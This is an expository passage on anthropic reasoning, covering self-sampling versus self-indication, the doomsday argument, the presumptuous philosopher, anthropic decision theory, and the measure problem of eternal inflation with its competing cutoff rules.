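Wilkinson's theories compare options once the possible futures have probabilities. Those probabilities may depend on each person's evidence that they exist and are one particular person among all who will ever live. Some philosophers think a universe with more observers deserves more credence simply because it has more of them. Others think our early place in human history is a reason to expect humanity to die out soon.

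### Self-sampling and self-indication

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two people, one in room 1 and one in an identical room 2. You wake up in one of these rooms. You know how the machine works, but not which room you're in. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from the actual observers of your kind. The probability of tails stays at 1/2, divided equally between the two people in the tails world. The self-indication assumption also weights each world by the number of such observers it contains. The tails world contains twice as many as the heads world, so the probability of tails rises to 2/3.

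Now you see that you are in room 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed heads and had a 1/2 chance of being there if it landed tails, so this observation halves the odds of tails.

| Probability of tails | Before seeing the door | After seeing "room 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Self-indication | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The usual rule for updating doesn't allow an answer of 1/2 both times, though that answer is tempting. With self-sampling, the number on a door is evidence about a fair coin, while with self-indication, merely waking up is evidence about it. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, with one person's two wakings in place of the two people.

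### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter was the first to apply self-sampling to the human species, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set out the doomsday argument clearly in print. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), works through an example in which either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. After considering nuclear war, asteroids and other known dangers, you give the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent.

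You also know that about 60 billion people were born before you. If you are a random human, the chance of having exactly this birth rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely if the total is small, and the odds change from 5 : 95 to

5 × 1,000 : 95 = 5,000 : 95.

The probability of the smaller total is now 5,000/5,095, or about 98 per cent.

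Bostrom compares this to drawing a ball from an urn. One urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million. You pick an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random, and get number 7. You should be 99.999 per cent sure that you picked the small urn. A single ball is enough to justify that confidence, which answers critics who say that a single sample is too small to tell us much.

The argument raises the probability of the smaller total, but the result still depends on the prior. Someone who begins with a one in a million credence in the smaller total ends up with about one in a thousand. The astrophysicist Richard Gott ignored the prior in his version, which uses only how long something has lasted. From the 60 billion births so far he infers, with 95 per cent confidence, that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more will follow, and he puts the chance that we will colonise the galaxy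 at about one in a billion. Bostrom objects that this leaves out everything else we know. If you are about to blow up Stonehenge tonight, its age is no reason to expect it to last. Leslie does use a prior, and he treats the result as a reason to work harder on preventing extinction, since an unexpectedly large effort would also be new evidence.

A Cro-Magnon could have made the doomsday argument and been wrong, but Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that a good method can mislead a few unlucky people. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, nine in ten will be right.

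The doomsday argument directly threatens the case for astronomical stakes. If we start with even odds between a total of 10¹¹ lives and a total of 10¹⁶, the size of Bostrom's cautious estimate, updating on our birth rank lowers the probability of the larger total to about one in 100,000. The expected total then falls from 5 × 10¹⁵ lives to 2 × 10¹¹. Positing a still larger future doesn't restore the stakes, because its probability would fall in proportion to its size. This is the same leverage penalty that Hanson used against Pascal's mugger, applied here to ordinary predictions about our own species.

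### Who counts as one of us?

Self-sampling needs a reference class, the set of observers from which you regard yourself as a random draw. The doomsday calculation used all humans, past and future, but it's not obvious whether the class should include Neanderthals, descendants who have redesigned their own brains, or aliens.

Leslie thinks one may choose the reference class to suit the question, just as someone counting the red balls in an urn may decide whether pink ones count as red. If you want to know how long two-armed humans will last, you leave out three-armed descendants. But then the prediction that the class will end soon could come true without anybody dying early, because humanity could gradually turn into something the class excludes.

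Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that "observer" has a sharp enough meaning for this kind of reasoning. He asks whether a Python program that prints one of its own variables is an observer, or two mirrors facing each other. Bostrom eventually proposes sampling moments of experience instead of whole people, and choosing the reference class so that the worst results disappear. Bostrom thinks this choice may always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior, and believes the doomsday argument fails because nothing compels us to put ourselves in a class with all the humans of the far future.

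The reference class still has to include at least everyone you might be, given what you know. Leaving one of them out would mean giving zero probability to something you might discover in the next minute. In the machine example, the class has to contain the people in both rooms.

Including aliens in the reference class can cancel the doomsday argument. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million civilisations that die out after 200 billion people and a million that reach 200 trillion. Nearly everybody belongs to a long-lived civilisation, so before you consider your birth rank, you should expect humanity to be long-lived. Your early birth rank then counts against this by a factor of 1,000, and the two effects cancel. This leaves the probability that the evidence about wars and asteroids supported. Applying self-sampling to humans alone gives the wrong answer because it leaves out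 people who belong in the reference class.

This works only if you know how many civilisations of each kind there are. If you only suspect that aliens exist, the doomsday argument becomes an argument that most intelligent species die out early, which makes it more likely that ours will too.

A more radical critic would discard the whole method. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* argues that it has no proper connection with the selection effects that statisticians study. Someone drew the ball from the urn, but no similar process picked you. Bostrom accepts this (he rules out a "time-travelling stochastic stork") and treats self-sampling only as a rule about how confident to be in one thing given another. That makes the rule coherent, but it also means that the urn example can't prove it, so someone can deny that they should have expected a random birth rank without making an arithmetic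 mistake.

### How self-indication cancels the shift

A person who accepts self-indication agrees that an early birth rank is evidence for a small total. They add that existing at all was evidence for a large one. The larger total has 1,000 times as many people in it, so it gets 1,000 times the weight before anyone looks at birth rank:

| Probability of the smaller total | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
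|---|---|---|
| From known dangers alone | 5% | 5% |
| After taking your existence into account | 5% | 0.005% |
| After taking your birth rank into account | 98% | 5% |

The cancellation is exact whatever the totals are, as long as both exceed 60 billion, because each of the two histories then contains one person with your birth rank.

Radford Neal reached a similar result in 2006 without any reference class. As Tomasik describes it, Neal's rule is to condition on everything you know about yourself and ask how likely each theory makes it that such a person exists. If you are the twelfth person ever born, a twelfth person with your traits is about equally likely to exist whether 15 people will ever live or 15 million. But in a large enough universe, somebody with exactly your memories is bound to exist somewhere, so every theory of such a universe makes that person's existence equally likely.

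Bostrom thinks the cancellation is the best thing about self-indication, and perhaps the only good thing. He considers cases where people don't know their birth rank, so nothing offsets the initial boost to the probability of populous worlds.

### The presumptuous philosopher

In the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, physicists in the year 2100 have two candidate theories of everything left. Both describe a finite universe, with a trillion trillion (10²⁴) observers according to T1 and a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) according to T2. The physical evidence is evenly balanced, but a simple experiment can settle the question. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, arguing that T2 is about a trillion times more likely because it implies a trillion times more observers.

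The physicists can't appeal to birth rank to answer the philosopher, because we don't know our rank among all observers in the universe. We know roughly how many humans came before us, but not how many observers of other species did.

Suppose the physicists run the experiment anyway, and it favours T1. The experiment gives the wrong answer once in a million times, so the philosopher's odds for T2 fall from a trillion to one to a million to one. Self-indication gives a similar result with the machine. If the machine has a one in a thousand chance of creating a million people and otherwise creates one, anyone who wakes up should be about 99.9 per cent sure that it created a million.

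Bostrom finds this absurd, since waking alone in a room is consistent with being the only person there. He thinks self-indication rests on a mistaken picture of where people come from. It would make sense if a messenger picked someone from a list of all possible people and then checked whether that person existed. But you could never have learned that you didn't exist. Only actual people consider the question, so Bostrom thinks you should regard yourself as a sample from actual people only.

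His last objection is that self-indication settles whether the universe is infinite, which seems to be a question for astronomers. Given one theory in which the universe is finite and another in which it contains infinitely many observers, self-indication gives the second theory a probability of one, however little other evidence supports it.

### In defence of the philosopher

In *A Stranger Priority*, his Oxford doctoral thesis, Carlsmith (2022) argues that self-indication is nevertheless the better view, and that accepting the philosopher's conclusion is "a bullet that we should consider biting". He thinks the view offers a single way to handle many puzzles that would otherwise each need a separate fix.

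Part of the defence is that self-sampling can be just as presumptuous. Bostrom himself gives an example in his book. Adam and Eve, the only two people so far, firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose a child would lead to 200 billion descendants, and the chance of such a deer is one in a million. If the deer doesn't come, Adam and Eve will be the first two of about 200 billion people. Self-sampling makes being one of the first two 100 billion times more likely if the deer does come, so they should be 100,000 to one confident that it will. Adam therefore seems able to make a deer appear by resolving to have a child, while the presumptuous philosopher claims only to know the size of the universe.

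Bostrom can avoid this result by putting Adam and his descendants in different reference classes, since Adam knows he isn't one of them. But Bostrom needs a good reason to separate them, other than that it avoids the result.

In the comments on Wei Dai's post *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher*, one reader defended the philosopher by pointing out that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so someone who had always bet on the larger universe would have done well. Another replied that the Steady State theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang and was still rejected. The historical record mildly supports the philosopher, but it can't justify odds of a trillion to one. A modest tendency for scientists to underestimate the size of the universe would explain it just as well.

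*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin, 2020) applies the philosopher's reasoning to a real scientific question, whether life can spread between stars on rocks. If it can, one origin of life could seed ten billion planets in a galaxy. Universes where this happens would then hold ten billion times as many planets with life, and we would probably be in one of them unless they were rarer than about one in ten billion. Turchin adds that self-sampling gives the same answer if both kinds of universe exist, because most actual observers would then live in universes where life spreads.

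Self-indication cancels the doomsday argument from birth rank, but it gives a different reason to worry. It raises the probability of worlds in which many species reach our stage. If life is common in our galaxy, the lack of any sign of other civilisations is evidence that few species get much further, perhaps because something destroys most of them at about our stage or a little later.

I find no comparable answer in the defence to the problem of large numbers. There could be an endless list of theories, each with half the prior probability of the one before it and a trillion times as many observers. Self-indication multiplies the two, so the weights grow without limit and have no finite sum. Every theory on the list then has a probability that is either zero or undefined. The value of Pascal's options grew without limit in the same way, but here the problem affects the probabilities themselves,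 before anyone has put a value on a life.

### Replacing credences with choices

Dai's post suggests a way to avoid the dispute. He writes that puzzles of this kind first led him to updateless decision theory. An updateless agent doesn't update even on its own existence, so T1 and T2 keep their even odds.

Dai turns the story into a decision by supposing that the physicists' experiment costs one dollar. If they skip it and assume T2, they will build a power plant that explodes and kills someone if T1 is true. A trillion times as many physicists face this choice under T2, where the universe is larger, as under T1. A policy of skipping the experiment therefore saves a trillion people a dollar each under T2 for every person it kills under T1. Whether that is a good trade no longer depends on whether existing is evidence for T2. Dai concludes that his theory turns problems about observers into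 problems of ethics.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works this out in detail. In the earlier example, a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. Suppose everyone it creates may buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The two people in the tails world are identical and have the same information, so they will both buy or both refuse. What is the most that each should pay?

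Someone who wants the largest total benefit counts both coupons in the tails world. A policy of buying has an expected value of

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive as long as the coupon costs less than £2/3. Someone who cares about the average benefit per person counts the tails world once:

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x.

This person should pay at most 50p. The first buyer acts like a believer in self-indication and the second like a believer in self-sampling, although they agree about the coin and neither assigns a probability to being in a particular room.

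Caring about a wider population has the same effect as widening the reference class. If ten bystanders also exist in both worlds and count towards the average, the highest acceptable price rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of bystanders grows. A selfish buyer will pay up to 50p if they care about whichever single person exists on heads, but up to £2/3 if they care only about a particular body and give no weight to a heads world where the machine made somebody else.

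The bet also shows why arguing about credences may not settle anything. A causal decision theorist who accepts self-indication gives tails a probability of 2/3, counts only her own coupon, and pays up to £2/3. An evidential decision theorist who accepts self-sampling gives tails a probability of 1/2, counts both coupons because her choice is evidence about the other person's, and also pays up to £2/3, so their purchases would not reveal their credences.

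But someone who combines self-indication with counting both coupons will pay up to 80p. At 75p she expects to gain, but the policy of buying at that price loses an average of 12.5p each time the machine runs, because she has counted the second person in both the probability and the payoff. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether causal decision theory can justify the policy that looks best in advance if we change the agent's self-locating beliefs.

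Because real people aren't identical, Armstrong's anthropic decision theory adds a rule that lets agents treat their choices as linked whenever believing in the link would make it true. They then maximise expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains.

### Does this solve the problem?

To analyse the doomsday argument, Armstrong considers two equally probable events, one that would ensure humanity's survival and one that has nothing to do with it. Suppose each has a probability of 1/2, and the population will be 200 trillion if humanity survives and 200 billion if it doesn't. Each event has a coupon that pays £1 if it happens. A person who cares about average welfare will value the coupon on the unrelated event about 500 times as highly as the one on survival. She thinks both events are equally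 likely, but she bets as if she expected doom because £1 raises the average more in a small population. A person who adds up welfare values the coupons equally and has no extra reason to fear extinction.

The presumptuous philosopher is harder to dismiss. If we use Bostrom's figures and assume that the larger universe contains a trillion times as many such philosophers, Armstrong's treatment implies that a selfish philosopher should bet on T2 at even odds. One who wants to maximise total welfare should still accept odds of a trillion to one, because the winnings would go to a trillion people. Armstrong says that this is no stranger than maximising expected utility when the utilities are large and the probabilities very small, but that is not very reassuring given the arguments about fanaticism.

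So the approach explains why an altruist would bet on the big universe without justifying the philosopher's confidence that it exists. The altruist bets this way because a correct bet does more good in a big universe, and he doesn't claim to know what the experiment will show. Tomasik similarly recommends that altruists act as if the universe were huge, even if the evidence can't tell us its size, because our decisions and those of our copies would then help more individuals. People who rejected the philosopher for being too confident can accept this, but it does very little to address the objection that tiny worlds end up with no influence over what to do.

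Critics of Dai's post complained that it shifts the difficulty onto unspecified preferences. One reader reported that he cared only about whichever universe was real, would therefore pay the dollar for the experiment, and must implicitly reject self-indication. Dai says he has gone back and forth between adjusting his morality to fit his beliefs about observers and doing the reverse. The translation is an advance for people with firm moral views, because it replaces an obscure question with one they can answer. It is less useful to someone who doesn't already know whether to care about totals or averages.

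A question also seems to remain for a person in one of the machine's rooms who has no bets to make and simply wonders how the coin landed. Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle it. In a thousand runs, about 500 people would wake after heads and 1,000 after tails, so two-thirds of the people would find that the coin had landed tails, but it would have done so in only half of the runs. Armstrong takes this ambiguity as a sign that probability is the wrong tool here. He may be right, but Bostrom's calculation of the value of survival begins with a probability that humanity will last, and people ask for that probability before they have decided whose welfare to count.

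## Counting observers in eternal inflation

The doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment involve finite numbers of observers. But inflation, the leading theory of the early universe, seems to imply that there are infinitely many observers, including infinitely many with exactly our memories. If so, cosmologists can't give the probability of any observation, even an ordinary laboratory result, until they have decided how to count observers.

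### How inflation becomes eternal

Inflation is a period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. It would explain why the microwave radiation left over from the early universe has the same intensity in every direction to one part in 100,000. In the simplest version, a false vacuum, which is a high-energy state of space with repulsive gravity, drives the expansion. The false vacuum decays at random, like a radioactive substance. Wherever it decays, its energy turns into hot matter and a region like ours begins. But the false vacuum expands faster than it decays, so it never runs out.

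Guth illustrates this in *Eternal inflation and its implications* with a bar of false vacuum. In each step the bar becomes three times as long and a third of it decays into a "pocket universe", a region that its inhabitants would take for the whole universe. The remaining two thirds are each as large as the original bar, and both go through the same process in the next step. After n steps there are 2ⁿ inflating regions and 2ⁿ − 1 pocket universes, and the process goes on forever.

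Inflation can also be eternal without a false vacuum. In some models, a field drives inflation as it gradually loses energy, like a ball rolling down a hill. While space stretches by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each direction, one region grows into e³, or about 20, regions of the original size. Quantum fluctuations push the field up the hill in some of these regions and down in others. If they push it up in more than one region in 20, the number of regions where the field is high on the hill keeps growing.

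String theory, an unconfirmed theory of particles and gravity, appears to allow about 10⁵⁰⁰ kinds of vacuum, each with its own apparent laws of physics. Eternal inflation could produce pocket universes of all these kinds. Many physicists like this idea because it might explain why the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, is more than 120 orders of magnitude below its natural scale. If life can arise only where the constant is tiny, nearly all observers will measure a tiny value.

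To test such an explanation, we need to know what most observers see. But infinitely many observers see each possible value, and their proportions depend on the order in which we count them, just as the proportion of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which we list them. We can't count pocket universes in the order they form, because no signal can pass from the beginning of one to the beginning of another, and relativity lets observers disagree about which of two such events came first.

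Cosmologists therefore choose a cutoff, a rule that selects a finite part of spacetime, and count the observers in that part. Under many of these rules, they then let the part grow without limit and find the values that the proportions of different kinds of observers approach. Different rules can give enormously different answers, and this is the measure problem of eternal inflation.

### The proper-time cutoff

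The most obvious rule counts events by proper time, the time shown by freely falling clocks. The clocks fill a small patch of inflating space and all start at zero. We count every event that happens before the local clock reads t, then let t grow.

If space stretches at a rate H in each of its three directions, the volume of the false vacuum grows as exp(3Ht), meaning e to the power 3Ht. The number of pocket universes that have formed grows at the same rate. Suppose one group of observers arises when their pocket universe has reached age A, and another group arises later, at age A + T. The first group appears before the cutoff only in pocket universes that formed by time t − A, and the second only in those that formed by t − A − T. The ratio of the first group to the second is therefore

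exp(3H(t − A)) / exp(3H(t − A − T)) = exp(3HT).

The cutoff time t cancels out, so moving the cutoff later doesn't reduce the bias towards early observers.

With slow growth, the bias would be mild. Suppose the volume doubles every billion years, and every pocket universe produces one civilisation at the age of 10 billion years and another at 14 billion. We would count 16 early civilisations for each late one, even though every pocket universe eventually produces both.

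Inflation is far faster than this. Guth puts the time constant of the growth at around 10⁻³⁷ seconds, so the number of pocket universes increases every second by a factor of exp(10³⁷), a number with about 4 × 10³⁶ digits. At any given time, nearly all pocket universes have only just formed. Guth calls this the youngness paradox. For example, our pocket universe could contain a civilisation one second more advanced than ours only if it were at least a second older than the minimum our existence requires. Under this rule, pocket universes that old are so rare that we should be practically certain no such civilisation exists. Guth jokes that this might explain why astronomers have found no alien signals, but he thinks it more likely that the rule is wrong.

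Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) show in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* that the rule also conflicts with the measured temperature of the background radiation. Our pocket universe is about 13.7 billion years old. With the still faster growth that string theory may allow, observers at an age of 13 billion years outnumber observers at our age by a factor of about exp(10⁶⁰), and no plausible difference in how often life arises could make up for that. Younger universes are hotter, so under the rule we should expect the radiation to be hotter than the measured 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The most common observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which quantum fluctuations assemble by chance in the hot early universe. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang tried several modifications of the rule, but none agreed with observation.

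### Boltzmann brains

Our own pocket universe may also produce too many observers very late. In about ten billion years, vacuum energy will dominate it. Matter will thin out until space is almost empty, with a temperature of 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. At any temperature above zero, particles will very occasionally come together by chance to form something complicated, such as a brain with all your present memories. Physicists call these accidental observers Boltzmann brains. If the vacuum is stable, they will keep appearing forever in an ever larger volume of space. Ordinary observers will die out, so Boltzmann brains will eventually outnumber them, however rarely they form.

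*Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) explains why this counts against a theory. If nearly everyone with your memories is a Boltzmann brain, the theory predicts that your next experience will be incoherent, because almost none of these brains has a stable world around it. But the world you see remains orderly. *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains* (2021) adds that the conclusion undermines itself. If we were Boltzmann brains, our memories of astronomy would have no connection to the actual universe, so we would have no evidence for the theory that led us to think we were Boltzmann brains.

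The physicist Don Page concluded that the least unattractive solution is for our vacuum to decay within about 20 billion years. Eternal inflation offers another solution, because it also produces infinitely many ordinary observers, so the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers depends on the measure. A measure therefore fails if Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers under it. Measures that count a pocket universe's whole history tend to fail, because that history includes the endless empty future. Cutoffs in time do better because they favour early observers. The same bias ruins the proper-time measure, but it is useful here if it is too weak to affect how old we expect our universe to be.

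### The scale-factor cutoff

De Simone and colleagues get a weaker bias by measuring time by how much space has expanded. Scale-factor time is the natural logarithm of the expansion factor a, so it advances by one unit whenever space stretches by a factor of e in each direction. Counting up to a fixed scale-factor time is like scattering dust evenly through the starting patch and stopping the count wherever expansion thins the dust below a chosen density.

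With this clock, a rapidly inflating vacuum has no advantage over a slow one, since both grow about twentyfold in volume per unit of time. Observers who arise after space has stretched by another 1 per cent are only about 3 per cent less numerous than those who arise before. At the present rate of expansion, this stretching takes about 140 million years, so the rule is compatible with a pocket universe as old as ours.

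Whether the measure passes the Boltzmann brain test depends on unknown physics. In any given vacuum, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers is roughly the rate at which the vacuum produces Boltzmann brains divided by the rate at which it decays. The measure passes if every vacuum that can produce them usually decays before producing many. De Simone and colleagues describe assumptions about string theory under which this would be true, but nobody knows whether they hold.

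The definition also has problems where space isn't expanding. Scale-factor time nearly stops inside galaxies, which no longer take part in the general expansion, and it runs backwards in regions that collapse. This matters because all the observers we know of live in a galaxy. De Simone and colleagues suggest several ways of smoothing the clock over larger regions, but find none clearly more plausible than the rest.

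### The four-volume cutoff

The scale-factor measure gives extra weight to pocket universes with a negative cosmological constant. Such a universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. Scale-factor time then falls, so a region that hasn't reached the cutoff when it starts to collapse never will, and everything in it is counted, up to the final crunch. Astronomers observe a positive cosmological constant, but Vilenkin and Yamada (2019) calculate in *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* that the scale-factor measure gives a positive value a probability of only 3 per cent.

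They propose counting spacetime volume instead. We divide the starting patch into tiny equal pieces and keep a running total for each. If a piece has expanded by a factor a in each direction, its volume has grown by a factor of a³, and its total after a proper time τ is

Ω = ∫ a³ dτ.

A piece of space that keeps its original size adds 1 to its total per unit of time, and one that has doubled in every direction adds 8. The total keeps rising even while space contracts. Counting stops in each piece when its total reaches a fixed value, which is the same for every piece. Because the two rules nearly agree in inflating regions, the new rule also avoids the youngness paradox, and it needs roughly the same assumptions as the old one to avoid Boltzmann brains.

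Under this measure, the probability of a positive cosmological constant rises to 8 per cent. Vilenkin and Yamada expect the true figure to be much higher because collapsing universes are more dangerous to life. Galaxies in them merge more often, and stars pass close to each other's planets. This is plausible, but their calculation doesn't include these effects. Without them, 8 per cent is too high to refute the measure but too low to count as much of a success.

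The measure also gives a 94 per cent chance that the curvature of space is as small as current observations require, but only about a 7 per cent chance that it is both within those limits and large enough to detect in future. These figures depend on an assumption about how often inflation lasts a long time inside a pocket universe. The figures for the cosmological constant depend on the assumption that the number of observers is proportional to the number of large galaxies.

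Other rules besides the four-volume rule also work in collapsing regions. Replacing the volume a³ in the integral with any positive power of it gives another clock that never runs backwards. Vilenkin and Yamada prefer the first power because it has a clear geometric meaning, but they hope a fundamental theory will eventually settle the matter.

### The causal patch

Raphael Bousso's causal patch measure counts only the events in the multiverse that could send a signal to the end of a single worldline, which is the path of one object through spacetime. In a universe whose expansion is accelerating, distant galaxies cross a horizon after which their light can never reach that worldline, so the measure excludes events that happen in them after the crossing.

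The idea comes from the study of black holes. Physicists have reason to think that the information in a collapsing star comes out in the black hole's radiation. That seems to create two copies of the same quantum state, one inside and one outside, which quantum mechanics forbids. But no observer could see both copies, so the contradiction disappears if a theory needs to describe only what one observer could access. *Making predictions in the multiverse* (Freivogel, 2011) applies this lesson to inflation, where the infinities come from regions that are permanently out of contact with each other.

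This measure explains the coincidence that vacuum energy began to dominate our universe at around the time observers appeared. Large values of the cosmological constant are more common among the possible vacua, so we should expect ours to be as large as other factors allow. But if vacuum energy takes over long before observers evolve, it drives nearly all the matter out of the patch, leaving few observers to count. The most likely value is therefore one where the two times roughly match. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) regard this as the measure's most important success.

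The weakness of the causal patch is that one must specify where the worldline begins. The proportions depend on how inflation started, whereas under the time cutoffs this dependence eventually disappears. In practice one averages over many worldlines, and Vilenkin and Yamada consider measures of this kind incomplete because the choice of worldlines is largely arbitrary. The measure also needs a rule to exclude worldlines that never end, since their patches can contain infinitely many observers.

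### Sleepers and the end of time

A cutoff in time falls in the middle of some people's lives, and Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin found that this leads to a paradox. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two people sleeps for a minute and which for an hour. Each wakes up without knowing how long they slept. What is the probability that it was a minute?

A cutoff can shift the probability of having taken a short nap away from the seemingly obvious half, even though every experiment has one short sleeper and one long sleeper. Suppose the multiverse grows fourfold in the 59 minutes between the two alarms. If 100 experiments began at least an hour before the cutoff, 400 began at least a minute before it. The count therefore includes 400 people waking from short naps and 100 waking from long ones, so the probability of a short nap is 80 per cent. If the sleepers then go back to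 bed until just over an hour after the coin toss, the two groups are equal in number when they wake again, and the probability returns to a half.

Under the scale-factor measure, the growth over 59 minutes is only about two parts in a hundred trillion, so nobody would notice the effect. The probability still changes, which is paradoxical because the sleepers seem to learn nothing new by waking up.

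Bousso and colleagues argue that waking up tells the sleepers that time hasn't ended. They take the cutoff to be a real boundary, where time ends. In the example, all 400 short sleepers wake up, but 300 of the 400 long sleepers reach the end of time before they wake. Someone who wakes is therefore more likely to have had a short nap, just as a patient who wakes after heart surgery has reason to think that the problem was minor.

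The same reasoning gives a probability distribution for when we will reach the boundary ourselves:

| Cutoff | Expected time left | Even chance that time ends within |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patch | 5.3 billion years | 3.7 billion years |
| Scale factor | 5 billion years | 3.3 billion years |
| Proper time | far less than a second | far less than a second |

On the first two sets of figures, time would probably last long enough for Bostrom's cautious future of a billion years on Earth, but a civilisation that spread to other stars would lose most of the time it might otherwise have had. At least under the causal patch measure, nobody could watch the end approach. An observer could see another object disappear only from within that object's future, and would reach the boundary before seeing anything.

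Moving the cutoff later would still cut some lives short, because more people are born in the meantime. If the population doubles every lifetime, half of all the people ever born are alive at the cutoff, however late it comes.

Another objection is that these interrupted lives are an artefact of the method. A census of a growing country also contains many children who haven't yet reached old age, but that doesn't mean they will die young. Bousso and colleagues reply by comparing two civilisations. In one, people eventually stop having children, and everyone already born dies of old age. In the other, a comet kills everybody. A census taken before the final date looks the same in both, so we need the complete history to know whether the interrupted lives are real. In an eternally inflating universe, the complete history is infinite and has no definite proportions. The cutoff defines them,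 so Bousso and colleagues conclude that there is no more complete count to check it against.

"Eternal inflation predicts that time will end" makes its conclusion conditional on three assumptions: the universe is eternally inflating, a purely geometric cutoff defines probabilities, and those probabilities are the relative frequencies of what happens before the cutoff. Anyone sure that time can't end has to give up at least one of them.

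### The cutoff as a mathematical limit

Guth and Vanchurin reply that physicists can describe the whole multiverse without a cutoff, by giving its initial state and the laws that govern how it changes. The cutoff is only a step in calculating a limit. Similarly, about half of the whole numbers from 1 to N are too large to double without exceeding N, however large N is. This doesn't mean that the whole numbers end or that half of them can't be doubled.

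They explain the change in the sleepers' probabilities as a "time-delay bias". Suppose each sleeper sends in a report on waking. Every experiment produces one report of a short nap and one of a long nap, but the short-nap reports arrive 59 minutes sooner, so in a multiverse that keeps growing they always arrive at a higher rate. The delay doesn't change which reports eventually arrive, only their order, but in an infinite collection a change of order is enough to change the proportions.

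Guth and Vanchurin also use bets to check that their account is consistent. Suppose the multiverse grows fourfold in the 59 minutes between the two possible waking times. A sleeper might then agree to pay the experimenter $1 on waking from a short nap and to receive $4 on waking from a long one. The experimenter, who is awake throughout, gives each outcome a probability of one half, so she seems to lose $1.50 on average. But there are four times as many $1 payments before the cutoff as $4 payments, so by that count she breaks even. She would also expect to break even if money in the bank grew fourfold in those 59 minutes. The cutoff thus has the same effect as a discount rate equal to the growth rate of the multiverse.

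This shows that one can use a time cutoff without contradiction and without an end of time. Guth and Vanchurin don't claim that it shows which measure is right, or that the sleeper should use a measure with a time cutoff.

### Olum's two axioms

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, argues that consistent bookkeeping isn't enough. He proposes two axioms for any acceptable measure:

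1. If you receive no new information between two times, and nobody's worldline begins or ends in between, the measure must give you the same probabilities at both.
2. If observers who can't tell their situations apart are together, they must agree on the chance of any event that they can all observe.

He then describes a machine that creates three people every hour, forever. One of the three has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but none of them has looked. They all know how the machine works, but not the hour in which it created them. The three can meet and talk, and they know that exactly one of them has the blue card. By the second axiom, each must assign probability 1/3 to their own card being blue.

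They then return to their rooms, and the machine silently regroups everyone into pairs, each with one blue card and one red. It pairs the two red-card holders from hour N with the blue-card holders from hours 2N − 1 and 2N. For instance, the two red-card holders from hour 5 join the blue-card holders from hours 9 and 10. The machine never runs out of people, so everyone gets a partner. Time passes more slowly in the rooms of those who have to wait, so that everyone has lived for exactly half an hour when the doors open again.

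Everyone knew in advance that this would happen, so nobody has learned anything. By the first axiom, each person must still assign probability 1/3 to their own card being blue. But each apartment now holds two people with exactly one blue card between them, so the second axiom requires 1/2, and no measure can satisfy both axioms.

A cutoff based on the machine's own clock gives 1/3 and then 1/2, which violates the first axiom. A cutoff based partly on how much time each person has experienced can give 1/3 on both occasions, but then some people talk to partners whom the count leaves out. If time really ends, both axioms hold, because the universe is finite. Olum objects that a finite universe doesn't need a measure. He sees no reason to invent a rule for an infinite universe and then treat it as a physical boundary. One could equally well conclude that inflation isn't eternal.

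Guth and Vanchurin would reject the first axiom, and Olum answers with a thought experiment. You are outside your house at noon, and exactly one of its two doors is unlocked. The multiverse is arranged so that your measure now gives the front door a 99 per cent chance of being the unlocked one, but will give the back door the same chance from ten seconds past noon, although nobody will touch the locks. At one second past noon a tiger appears, and you are ten seconds' run from either door. If you run to the front door, you will be nearly sure when you arrive that it is locked. On the betting analysis, you should run to the back door, even though you are nearly sure when you set off that it is locked.

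The story gives a good reason not to treat these changing numbers as ordinary degrees of confidence. It seems that a person who knows what they will believe in ten seconds, and knows that no evidence will cause the change, should believe it already. The machine is less convincing as a model of the real universe, where nobody regroups people across distant regions. Olum offers a version with exponential growth, in which people with red cards wait only an hour for a partner from the next batch. He also accepts that some measures based on whole pocket universes can satisfy both axioms if the pocket universes never collide. But those measures predict too many Boltzmann brains.

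### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, calls the measure problem unsolved. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports no consensus on a natural measure. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) criticises inflation because the theory's predictions vary widely with an arbitrary choice of cutoff.

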